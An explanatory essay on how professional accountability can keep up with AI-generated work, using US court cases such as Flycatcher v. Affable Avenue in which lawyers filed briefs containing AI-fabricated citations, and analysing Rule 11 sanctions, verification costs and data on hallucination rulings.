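# How professional accountability can keep pace with the volume of AI-generated work

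## Why one signature no longer guarantees that the work was checked

Professional accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or firm to explain a piece of work, correct it, and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Lawyers carry this duty for their court filings, doctors for their diagnoses, consultants for their reports and researchers for their articles. A name on the document usually shows who is accountable. Many of these professionals now draft with generative AI, and the drafts sometimes cite cases, quotations or papers that do not exist, errors often called hallucinations. The problem became widely known in 2023 through Mata v. Avianca, a New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Legal filings remain the best-documented example because courts publish the errors and the penalties.

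### What a signature certifies

In US federal courts, the current Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as given in Justia's *Rule 11*, requires at least one named lawyer to sign every paper, or the party if the party has no lawyer. Whoever presents the paper certifies that they first made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

A lawyer who signs a court filing has a personal duty to check it. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a lawyer who had signed papers accusing the other side of forgery without properly investigating the claim. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that a signer cannot leave it to a trusted subordinate or partner to make sure that a paper is sound. By signing, lawyers represent that they have applied their own judgment, which Scalia called a "personal, nondelegable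 responsibility". Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented on whether the law firm could be punished too (a 1993 amendment to the signing rule largely adopted his position), but he agreed that the individual signer was responsible. He added that requiring a name has a practical use, because disputes over a filing often come up months or years later and the court needs one person who can answer questions about it.

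Signers need not have written the work themselves. Partners have always signed briefs that juniors drafted. They vouch for their own reading and inquiry, and they can be made to explain the result and pay for any errors. Clients value this accountability too. LLRX's *The accountability premium* describes part of a lawyer's fee as the price of having somebody to hold responsible and funds to cover a loss, and warns that this is worth little if the lawyer only rubber-stamps machine-generated work.

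People could sign work without properly checking it long before AI. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), a directory publisher had accused a competitor of copying ten entries that the publisher said it had deliberately falsified as traps. The publisher's president signed the application. The judge's law clerk then spent one hour, or six minutes per entry, telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained no false information. The trial court threw out the suit and ordered the publisher to pay $13,865.66. The Supreme Court agreed that good faith was no defence, because the inquiry before signing had to be objectively reasonable.

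### Drafting time and checking time

Readers could mostly rely on a signature when the work was slow, though it never proved that anyone had done such a check. A lawyer writing a brief by hand had to open the cases to find passages worth quoting, so drafting involved some checking, and nobody could sign more briefs than they and their juniors had time to write. Similarly, according to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, a credible scientific paper used to take so much effort that its publication was some evidence of real work.

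Suppose a lawyer has a brief with 40 citations and spends five minutes checking each, or 200 minutes in total. A quick database search would show whether a case exists, and the rest of the five minutes is for catching a misrepresented source, meaning a real case cited for something it does not say. Suppose also that the lawyer works 20 eight-hour days a month, or 9,600 minutes, and that drafting time falls from two days to ten minutes.

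| | Drafting by hand | Drafting with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to draft one brief | 960 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Briefs drafted in a month, doing nothing else | 10 | 960 |
| Briefs checked in a month, doing nothing else | 48 | 48 |
| Briefs both drafted and checked in a month | 8 | 45 |
| Share of the working time that goes on checking | 17% | 95% |

A lawyer who checks everything can now finish 45 briefs a month instead of 8, but nothing prevents a lawyer from signing more. A lawyer who signs 100 briefs a month spends 1,000 minutes drafting them and has 8,600 minutes left. That is enough time to check 43 of them properly, or to spend about two minutes on each citation in all 100. If the lawyer checks 43 properly, the other 57 carry the same signature without having been checked.

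Other people then have to do the checking. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that a scientific author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it must reconstruct it separately. For a legal brief, those readers are the opposing lawyer and the judge's staff.

No single lawyer will find clients for 960 briefs a month, and the calculation matters only if the volume of work rises. In litigation it may well rise, because each side has to answer what the other files. Justin Curl suggested on a Lawfare podcast that the amount of work on each side could go up now that both sides are so productive.

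More accurate models would help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, points out that greater accuracy lowers the error rate but can also increase the volume of work. Suppose a lawyer goes from filing 10 briefs a month, with one bad citation in every 100, to filing 100 briefs a month, with one in every 500. The error rate falls by four-fifths, but at 40 citations per brief, the number of bad citations reaching the court each month doubles from four to eight.

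### The accountability lag

Stanford Law School calls the general problem the "accountability lag," the widening gap between how fast AI expands consequential action and how fast institutions can govern that action. The gap widens because generating one more document with AI costs almost nothing, while answering for it properly requires someone's attention to that particular document.

The same post borrows the term "elasticity" from economics, where it means the percentage change in one quantity divided by the percentage change in another. "Accountability elasticity" is the degree to which an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows as its output grows. At a value of one, accountability keeps pace with output. In the example above, potential output rises 96-fold and checking capacity stays at 48 briefs, so the elasticity of checking is zero.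 When an institution produces work faster than it can meaningfully take responsibility for it, the excess accumulates as "governance debt".

The post offers a question rather than a formula: if use of an AI system increased a hundredfold, who would review the additional decisions, who could stop the system, and who would investigate a failure and answer to the person affected? Organizations can easily evade this question by keeping a named reviewer but allowing less time for each decision. At the health insurer Cigna, for example, doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied in batches. The elasticity is still a rather loose measurement because it combines several capacities that can change separately. A firm could double its complaints staff without checking one more document.

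In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially with computing power and accumulated knowledge, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. Verification therefore becomes the scarce input, and some tasks end up cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm can rationally release such work unchecked, because it keeps the gains while other people carry much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink, since people learn to check by doing the junior work that AI now takes over. They warn against using AI to check AI, because systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors.

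A simple formula in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) shows what partial automation of checking buys. Let *m* be the share of the checking that software can do at any volume, *C* the human checking capacity available, and *L* the human checking that the volume of work calls for. When *C* is smaller than *L*,

checked share = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *C*/*L*.

If software handles a fifth of the checking and people can cover half of the rest, the share of checking that gets done is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This slightly overstates the coverage, because if each document needs both kinds of check, only half of the documents have been fully checked.

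The economists' result depends heavily on the effort of verification being hard to reduce, but there is some evidence that better tool design can reduce it. *The Checking Problem* (2026) measured how much of an AI tool's output a regulated firm would have to review to stay within a set error tolerance. With a plain tool, the firm had to review everything, because the tool gave no indication of confidence that reviewers could use to decide what to skip. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share to 49%, and the error tolerance held in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own answers lowered the share only slightly further, to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long and broke the error limit. If review of legal briefs could be cut by about half in the same way, the lawyer in the example could check about 98 a month instead of 48, which is a worthwhile gain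 but a small one beside a 96-fold increase in what the lawyer can draft.

### Punishing afterwards or checking beforehand

Institutions can respond to faulty work at two points. An after-the-fact sanction is a penalty for faulty work that somebody has already filed or delivered and somebody else has found to be faulty, such as a fine, an order to pay the other side's legal fees, a suspension or a refund. Engineered oversight means checks built into the process before the work takes effect, such as software checks, sampling, required sign-off or limits on volume. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes a limit on volume. Each submission gets a score that estimates how much reviewing effort it will need, based on features a computer can count, and the institution caps the total score it admits in each period. Nobody has to decide at that stage whether a submission is correct.

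Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making people pay for harm they cause with regulating their conduct in advance. The choice, in Shavell's analysis, depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer can pay for the harm, whether the wrongdoer may escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Shavell had accidents and pollution in mind, and a fine for a bad legal brief is not quite the same as damages for an injury, but the reasoning carries over fairly well.

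A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the mathematics. A party spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of causing harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A party who faces only liability minimizes something smaller:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance of being sued and *y* is what the party owns. Whenever *q* is below one or *y* is below *h*, the party takes too little care.

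Suppose one citation in 100 is fabricated, independently of the others. An unchecked brief with 40 citations then has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one fabrication. If each faulty brief costs the court and the opponent $10,000, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the 200-minute check costs $1,000 and prevents an expected $3,300 of harm, so it is clearly worth doing. But if only one faulty brief in four leads to a penalty, and the penalty equals the harm, a lawyer who skips the check expects to lose about $830, which is less than the check costs. A court could restore the incentive by quadrupling the penalty, but only if the lawyer could pay $40,000.

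Lawyers' knowledge of their own work is a reasonably good argument for sanctions. They know which passages a model wrote and how familiar they are with the cases, while the court sees only the finished filing. An authority that cannot tell careful parties from careless ones has to set a uniform standard, which is too strict for some and too lenient for others. The lawyers' advantage shrinks if professionals underestimate how often their tools are wrong. In Shavell's model, a regulator with better information about the general risk can correct for this.

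A large firm can cover the cost of a bad filing, but a litigant without a lawyer may have little money and has no law licence to suspend.

The most serious weakness of sanctions is probably that somebody has to notice the fault first. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (Rose-Ackerman, 1994) cites research that gives an idea of the possible scale in medicine, Patricia Danzon's study of California hospitals in 1974. About one in 126 patients was injured through negligence, at most one in ten of those injured filed a claim, and 40% of the claims led to payment. So at most about 4% of negligent injuries ended in any payment. Courts may catch more faults, since an opposing lawyer has every reason to look for mistakes, but a professional's incentive to check the work depends on how often somebody does look.

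Sanctions are cheaper to run as long as harm is rare. Shavell (2005) observes in *Liability for Accidents* that a liability system incurs administrative costs only when harm occurs, and Shavell (2012) adds that courts can therefore afford to examine conduct in more detail than regulators usually do. This advantage shrinks as volume grows, because every faulty filing needs its own inquiry into who did what, whereas an automated check costs roughly the same small amount per filing however many there are.

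Shavell concluded that it is generally best to use both prior rules and liability. The regulator can then set a lower minimum than it would need without liability, and the threat of liability pushes the riskier parties to do more than the minimum. The exception is when penalties are so unlikely, or wrongdoers so poor, that liability adds nothing and prior rules must be used alone.

Certification, a signed statement that a specified check has been done, combines the two approaches. Shavell gives the example of an architect who must sign a statement that a hotel would survive an earthquake before the hotel can open. The requirement applies in advance, and an architect who would be liable for a collapse has a reason to refuse. A court that demands a certificate with each brief likewise asks for the check before the brief takes effect and relies on later punishment to deter false statements.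 It takes the lawyer in the example 200 minutes to do the check and certify it truthfully, but only a few seconds to sign without checking, and the clerk who accepts the certificate cannot tell whether the check was done.

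## Punishing the lawyer: Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

A signature on a US federal court paper is a certificate of this kind. In June 2025 one lawyer in a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, complained that another had signed a brief full of false citations. The court took almost sixteen months to deal with the consequences, and during that time Judge Katherine Polk Failla gave judgment against a client because of what its lawyer had filed.

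Flycatcher, a toy company, sued a group of online sellers in December 2024 for offering its toys at unusually low prices. According to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*, Flycatcher alleged that thieves had taken the toys from three trucks bound for Walmart, but did not accuse the sellers of stealing them. One of the sellers was Affable Avenue, whose lawyer, Steven Feldman, practised alone.

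### The brief of June 2025

On 20 June 2025 Feldman filed a brief asking Failla to dismiss the claims against Affable. It cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Another seller, Top Experience, had filed its own motion the same day, and its lawyer, Joel MacMull, found the problem within two days. He listed at least 13 non-existent cases and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman quoted. He also noticed that the brief opened with two largely identical introductions, which made him suspect that a language model had written it.

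MacMull emailed the list to Feldman on 22 June and asked him to withdraw the brief and explain himself to the court by five o'clock the next day. Feldman replied that he could not verify some citations because he had given up an expensive database subscription. He promised replacements and asked MacMull to "run" the new draft, which MacMull and Failla both took to mean that Top's lawyers should check Affable's citations. MacMull refused but gave him another day. On 24 June Feldman falsely told MacMull that he had already notified the court. Two days later MacMull wrote to Failla, who that same day ordered Feldman to explain in writing why she should not strike the brief and sanction him.

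### How Rule 11 works

Anyone who signs a paper filed in federal court certifies four things after a reasonable inquiry: the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment; its legal arguments rest on existing law or on serious reasons for changing it; its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation; and its denials of the other side's claims have a similar basis. Citing a fabricated case breaches the second promise, because a fabricated case is not existing law.

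The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, has set a minimum for what counts as "reasonable inquiry" into citations. In Park v. Kim (2024), a lawyer had cited a case that ChatGPT invented. The court held that lawyers must at least read the cases they rely on, and so confirm that they exist, and it referred the lawyer to its disciplinary panel. Failla cited Park in her first order to Feldman.

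Proceedings over a breach can start in two ways. An opponent can serve the signer with a motion for sanctions, but must then wait 21 days before filing it. If the signer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. The drafters of the rule added this "safe harbor" in 1993, when they also made sanctions discretionary. Under the 1983 version, a judge who found a breach had to impose a sanction. The judge can also act without a motion by issuing an order to show cause, which describes the suspect conduct and gives the signer a chance to respond. The signer then has no right to avoid a sanction by withdrawing the paper.

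The route affects what the judge has to find and who can receive any money. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, disagrees with the Second Circuit on one point.

| | Opponent's motion | Judge's own order to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| Time to withdraw the paper without penalty | 21 days | None by right |
| Fault required in the Second Circuit | Unreasonable conduct | Bad faith |
| Fault required in the First Circuit | Unreasonable conduct | Culpable carelessness |
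| Money payable under Rule 11 | Penalty to the court, or the opponent's fees | Penalty to the court only |

MacMull never served a formal motion. If he had served one on 22 June, Feldman would have had until mid-July to withdraw the brief. Writing to the judge was much quicker, but when a case proceeds that way, a New York judge has to find bad faith before punishing the lawyer.

The New York City Bar Association's *Report on 1993 Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure* (2023) points out that judges have other sources of power besides Rule 11. Courts have inherent authority to make people who act in bad faith pay the other side's fees, and a federal statute lets them charge a lawyer for needlessly multiplying the proceedings. Failla eventually used both, along with Rule 11.

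### Two more false filings

Feldman filed his *Response to Order to Show Cause* (2025) on 11 July, a day late. He accepted full responsibility but argued against any sanction, saying the errors were inadvertent and came from "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms". He had done some of the research in December 2024 with Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later folded into its more expensive Westlaw database, and he said he could not verify that research because he had dropped his subscription. He asked to file a corrected brief. He also quoted a long passage from *Fahrenheit 451* and compared himself to the scribes of ancient Assyria. Three days later he filed a letter whose first paragraph was one garbled nine-line sentence, and the difference in style led Failla to read the earlier response more closely.

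She found another false citation in it. Feldman had argued that he behaved better than the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca, and had quoted a criticism of them that he attributed to the Mata decision. The quotation does not appear in that decision, and a Google search showed that it came from a 2023 article on a law firm's website. In an order of 18 July, Failla rejected the claim that the original errors were inadvertent, because Feldman had a duty to verify his cases and had chosen not to. She refused to let him file a corrected brief and summoned him to a hearing.

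On 8 August, two weeks before the hearing, Feldman asked to file another brief and attached a copy. MacMull checked this one too. The brief gave two law-report references for a case called Himmelstein v. Comcast, but one led to a criminal appeal and the other to a dispute about pet stores. Feldman needed a different Himmelstein decision, which he and other lawyers in the lawsuit had already cited correctly.

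Feldman blamed a clerical error. In a letter of 12 August, he also complained that opinions available only in a proprietary database are hard to trace. That is a fair point about legal research in general, but it did not apply here because the correct Himmelstein decision is in the ordinary published reports. Failla told him to stop filing explanations and warned that she was considering a range of sanctions, including a default judgment against his client.

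### Three rounds of AI review

At the hearing on 22 August, Failla put Feldman under oath and asked how he had prepared the June brief. Many of his answers were evasive or contradictory, but he described the final stages. He had found cases through Google, Google Scholar and vLex, a research service with AI features. He then ran some of the arguments through vLex, put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and ran it through AI once more. He admitted he had never fully checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the two main legal databases, at a bar association library, but said he had not had time to go.

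Feldman suspected that one of the AI reviews had introduced the false citations. Failla did not believe him, and concluded that AI had invented the cases and he had not verified them.

On either account, the three rounds did very little. If each round had independently caught half of the fabricated cases, one in eight would have survived all three. The 14 survivors would then imply about 112 fabrications at the start, which is hardly credible for a brief that ended up citing 60 cases. It seems more likely that the tools missed the same fabrications, as Catalini and colleagues warn can happen when AI checks AI, or that they didn't check whether the cases existed at all. Feldman's first email to MacMull points to the second explanation, because it shows he relied on the tools despite knowing that they did not verify Westlaw citations.

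Feldman could have checked all 60 citations in five hours at five minutes each, the rate used in the earlier example. Checking only whether each case existed would have taken perhaps one hour.

### Bad faith and carelessness

The case that Feldman misquoted, Mata v. Avianca (2023), set the pattern for later ones. Roberto Mata was suing the airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief, and a colleague signed it without checking the cases. When the airline's lawyers could not find several of them, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed text that ChatGPT had generated. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He based his finding of bad faith largely on how they behaved once they had reason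 to doubt the cases, and remarked that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

Castel needed that finding because he had started the sanctions proceedings himself. The requirement comes from the Second Circuit's *In Re Pennie & Edmonds LLP* (2003). A trial judge had sanctioned a law firm for filing a client's false sworn statement, although he accepted that the firm had acted in good faith. The Second Circuit overturned the sanction. It held that a judge who starts the proceedings must find subjective bad faith, because the lawyer has no safe harbor. Subjective bad faith means that the lawyer knew the filing was improper or deliberately avoided finding out. The court feared that a lower standard would lead lawyers to withhold evidence they honestly believed, in case a judge later found the belief unreasonable. In 2013 the Second Circuit also threw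 out a $7,500 sanction against an employment lawyer because the trial judge had applied the wrong standard.

The First Circuit disagreed in Young v. City of Providence (2005). It read the rule as not requiring bad faith and thought culpable carelessness could be enough. Some trial judges elsewhere also apply an objective test. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces a ruling by Judge Kai Scott in Pennsylvania, who had ordered a lawyer to explain his citation of a made-up case. The lawyer blamed a looming deadline and an opponent who would not discuss the dispute with him. Scott asked only whether the lawyer should have known his citations were wrong, and held that he should have.

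In United States v. Cohen (2024), a careless lawyer went unpunished because of the bad-faith standard. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, wanted an early end to the court supervision that followed his prison sentence. He found three helpful cases with Google Bard, a chatbot he took for a powerful search engine, and sent them to his lawyer, David Schwartz. Schwartz thought they came from another of Cohen's lawyers and cited them in the motion to end supervision without checking them. None of the cases existed. Judge Jesse Furman called the mistake certainly negligent and perhaps grossly negligent, but he found no bad faith and imposed no sanction. Yet Schwartz had signed the motion relying on what he thought was a trusted colleague's work, which is almost exactly what the Supreme Court ruled out in Pavelic. A judge in the First Circuit could probably have sanctioned him.

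The worry about lawyers holding back makes much less sense for fabricated citations than for a client's doubtful testimony, where lawyers have to decide how much to believe. A lawyer who has to confirm that a case exists loses no argument worth making. A better reason for the strict standard is that a judge who starts sanctions proceedings on their own initiative is accuser, fact-finder and sentencer at once. Failla acknowledged this danger when she described the need for restraint.

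Failla could find bad faith without proof that Feldman knew the cases were fake. She relied on conscious avoidance, which means being aware that something is very probably true and avoiding confirmation of it. She found that Feldman knew the risk when he wrote the first brief, and she had warned him about it in writing before he filed the other two papers. Conscious avoidance should become easier to prove, since few lawyers can still say they have never heard of chatbots inventing cases. That may narrow the gap between the circuits in practice, though a lawyer who trusts a colleague's research, as Schwartz did, would still have a defence in New York.

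### The judgment and the fees

On 5 February 2026 Failla struck Affable's motion from the record and entered a default judgment against the company. In a default judgment the court treats the claims as established without a trial, which leaves only the amount of damages to settle. She postponed that question until the claims against the other sellers are resolved.

Failla weighed five factors that New York's federal courts use before ending a case as a punishment: bad faith, harm to the other parties, whether there is a pattern, whether the offender corrected the misconduct, and whether it is likely to happen again. All five went against Feldman. The repetition counted most, since he had filed two more false citations after learning that the court was considering sanctions. Failla said she objected to lawyers filing AI's results unverified, not to their using AI for research and writing.

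She also gave MacMull permission to claim his fees. He first tried to collect the money directly, but Feldman gave him the "runaround", as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) gives the figures from the judge's second ruling, on 9 October 2026. MacMull asked for $43,086.59, at $575 an hour. Feldman argued that the work had been unnecessary. Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to report their opponents' false citations, and that MacMull had saved the court a lot of time. She took 10% off the fees, largely because Feldman, as a sole practitioner, had limited means, and ordered him to pay $38,877.59 within 30 days.

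The $4,209 reduction implies fees of $42,090, or about 73 hours of work at MacMull's rate. Five hours of checking would have avoided that work.

National Law Review suggests that awards like this may give lawyers a financial reason to look for fabricated citations in their opponents' briefs. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, reports that another court awarded fees for the same kind of work in October 2025. If the practice spreads, it should make detection more likely, addressing the greatest weakness of after-the-fact sanctions. But the reward is slow and uncertain. MacMull had to press Feldman for the money, go back to the judge, and settle for a reduced sum more than fifteen months after he found the errors.

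The public also paid, because nobody reimburses a court for a judge's time. Failla issued at least six orders and opinions on the matter and held a sworn hearing. Five and a half months passed between the hearing and the default judgment, and another eight before the fee award. Better scheduling might have shortened the waits, but not the steps themselves, because a lawyer facing punishment has a right to notice and a chance to respond.

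### Whether the penalty was too severe

Small penalties give lawyers little reason to check citations. At $300 an hour, the rate in the earlier example, checking 60 citations costs a lawyer $1,500. If the penalty is $2,500, skipping the check saves money on average unless the chance of that penalty is above 60%. The threshold is 30% for the $5,000 penalty in Mata and about 4% for the $38,877.59 that Feldman owes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reports that a judge in the same New York district imposed just $2,500 on a lawyer who had filed two briefs with fabricated cases and never coherently explained where they came from. This calculation leaves out the damage to a lawyer's reputation, which may well be the greater harm. It also assumes that lawyers weigh the risks, but Feldman kept filing false citations under direct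 threat of sanctions.

That persistence is the best argument for what Failla did. Warnings had failed, Feldman had no convincing plan to change, and the other parties kept spending money on his mistakes. Failla also had precedent for making the client bear the consequences. In Link v. Wabash Railroad (1962), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of an injured man's lawsuit after his lawyer missed a pretrial conference. The majority reasoned that the man had freely chosen his lawyer, and that sparing him would make the other side suffer for the lawyer's failings. Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting to punishing a client for his lawyer's neglect.

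Black's objection applies strongly to Affable. Failla did not find that the company knew about the false citations, and a business that hires a lawyer can hardly be expected to look up the cases in the lawyer's briefs. Rule 11 bars monetary sanctions against a represented client for a lawyer's baseless legal arguments. A default judgment is not formally a monetary sanction, and Failla also relied on her inherent powers, but Affable will probably have to pay damages because of the judgment.

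Affable could sue Feldman for malpractice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that this is presumably the client's remedy, and the majority in Link pointed to it too. To win more than token damages, Affable would generally have to prove that a competent lawyer would have got it a better result. Unless insurance covered the loss, Affable would then have to collect from Feldman, whose fee bill Failla had just reduced because of his limited means. Shavell's problem of the wrongdoer who cannot pay for the harm therefore recurs, with the client as the victim.

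Other courts have dealt with repeated or evasive misconduct without deciding the case against the client. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* compares Flycatcher with LeTennier, a New York appeal in which the lawyer also showed no contrition and paid $5,000 for the fabricated citations. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* covers a lawsuit in Failla's district whose plaintiff kept filing motions full of fabricated cases, in breach of an earlier order restricting such filings. The judge struck the motions and awarded the defendants their fees. In the October 2025 ruling that Barago describes, the court let the offending side refile its motion without the fabricated cases but barred it from adding new authority or argument.

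By August 2025 Failla had good reason not to trust Feldman with another brief. But she could have struck the motion, removed him from the case and given Affable a deadline to find a new lawyer and answer the complaint. A defendant normally has to answer when a motion to dismiss fails. She wrote in her opinion that she had carefully considered lesser sanctions, but she did not discuss this one. It would have delayed Flycatcher's case somewhat further, and Affable would have kept the chance to contest the trademark claims.

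## Whether sanctions deter: the record of court decisions since 2023

Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the offender and others in a similar position, so a sanction succeeds under the rule if other lawyers start checking their citations. Steven Feldman kept filing false citations under direct threat, but one stubborn lawyer is weak evidence about the rest of the profession. The best evidence about other lawyers is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions from around the world maintained by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Demir notes in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) that the database listed 2,203 matters by the fall of 2026, 1,264 of them from that year.

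### What the database counts

Charlotin adds a decision when a court or tribunal discusses AI use in more than a passing remark and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. Most entries concern fabricated citations, but false quotations and misrepresented sources also qualify. He includes a few decisions where one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, which he describes as a judgment call. Many of the listed decisions end in a warning or no action, so an entry does not necessarily mean a sanction.

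The database misses many fabricated citations because no judge writes about them. Some go unnoticed, some are in briefs that lawyers withdraw within the 21-day safe harbor, and some are ignored by judges. The database is also crowd-sourced, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), so it depends partly on what contributors happen to see.

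UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares Charlotin's total with those from Lexis and Westlaw, which both attach a warning to decisions that mention suspected fake authorities. In early June 2026, Lexis had 889 such US decisions and Westlaw had 797, against Charlotin's 1,058. Charlotin's list is probably the fullest of the three, though the library compared only totals, not individual cases. None of the three shows how many AI-drafted filings went unchallenged, so these figures are not error rates.

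Secondhand analyses of the database can be unreliable. Straight Arrow News' *Where does the most AI legal slop come from?* reports a study by Laine AI, which sells legal drafting software. The study ranked North Dakota and South Dakota first and second among the states, with 109 and 82 cases. It found only 44 cases in federal courts, while UNC Law Library put the federal total at about 720. The likely explanation is that Charlotin abbreviates the Northern and Southern Districts of every state as "N.D." and "S.D.", and that someone counted cases from those federal courts, including the ones in Chicago and Manhattan, as Dakota cases.

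### Rulings by year and quarter

In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, written for the Maryland State Bar Association, Langham (2026) broke down the US entries as of 27 July 2026. There were 11 in 2023 and 37 in 2024, and the numbers rose sharply after that.

| US decisions | 2025 | 2026 to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented litigants | 308 (59%) | 405 (61%) |
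| Lawyers | 208 (40%) | 256 (38%) |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a referral for discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the whole database on 12 October and found 1,492 US decisions. Of these, 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The few remaining entries concern judges and expert witnesses.

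The quarterly trend is less discouraging. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. This is consistent with 2026 having already passed the 2025 total, because 2025 began with few cases. Laine AI counted 25 US cases in the first quarter of 2025 and 249 in the fourth. A year that starts near that fourth-quarter level can pass the previous year's total within a few months, even if the count falls every quarter.

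US cases probably fell in the second quarter of 2026, although some published figures seem to show a rise. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives 574 US cases for the first half of the year, and Laine AI counted 237 for the first quarter, which would leave 337 for the second. But the 237 was probably an early count, since Charlotin keeps adding older decisions as people find them. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) mentions more than 220 federal cases in the first quarter. Federal courts produce about two-thirds of the US entries, so the real first-quarter total was perhaps 320, which leaves about 250 for the second.

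The growth of the US total is another rough check. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) put the total at about 800 in early April, when Charlotin still thought the rate was rising. The database then gained about 30 US entries a week until the start of June, and 23 or 24 a week from June to October. So there was probably a real fall in the spring, followed by something closer to a plateau. Late entries may shrink the third-quarter fall, because the latest months are always the least complete.

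Canada may be an exception. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports a separate count by the website Courtready, which found 8 Canadian decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 between January and 24 September 2026. Courtready had added another 26 by 4 November, and the numbers show no sign of falling so far.

These are the dates of rulings, which can come long after the filing. In Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission, the opposing lawyer pointed out fabricated citations in April 2025, and the judges questioned the lawyer responsible in November and fined him in March 2026. Failla took seven and a half months to impose a penalty for the first Flycatcher brief. Warnings usually come faster, but many of the rulings from spring 2026 must concern papers filed in 2025, so a heavy penalty in March 2026 can hardly explain a fall in rulings that began in April.

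### What courts impose

Most decisions in the database cost the offender no money. The share of US decisions with a monetary sanction halved between 2025 and the first seven months of 2026, and the share with a disciplinary referral fell by more, although Langham reads the figures as a sign that judges have run out of patience. Part of this drop is due to timing. Of 50 consecutive entries from late May 2026, five were orders telling a lawyer to explain, and a fine may have followed later. About a third of the 50 ended in a warning or an admonishment, 11 had no recorded consequence, and only five cost anybody money, in amounts from 100 Canadian dollars to $22,749.

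Lawyers fare worse than other litigants. By Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 US decisions involving a lawyer (27%) include a dollar amount, which may be a fine or an award of the other side's fees. The median is $3,000, and 69 of the amounts are $5,000 or more. The lawyer received a professional sanction in 116 decisions (20%).

Courts can respond very differently to similar faults. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in the Seventh Circuit in which a creditor's lawyer filed a brief full of false citations. The majority merely reminded the lawyer to take care, over a dissent by Judge David Hamilton, who wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which reviews the orders in 19 US matters, includes much harsher responses from other courts. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit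 suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months, and a federal court in Mississippi barred two lawyers from appearing there for two years.

The largest US penalty in the database comes from Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a federal case in Oregon. Three briefs cited 15 non-existent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real authorities. After the problem was discovered, one of the lawyers filed amended briefs that removed the fake citations but kept the statements of law they had been cited for. The court called this a "coverup". In December 2025 it struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the claims they supported, and by March 2026 it had ordered two lawyers to pay a total of $110,204.38.

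The record penalty of $110,204.38 consisted of a $15,500 fine, at $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation, and $94,704.38 for the opponents' legal fees. About six-sevenths of it therefore depended on how much the other side had spent. At the same rates, the fine in Doiban would have been at least $16,500, but the state appeals court set it at $10,000, partly because the lawyer had adopted new procedures.

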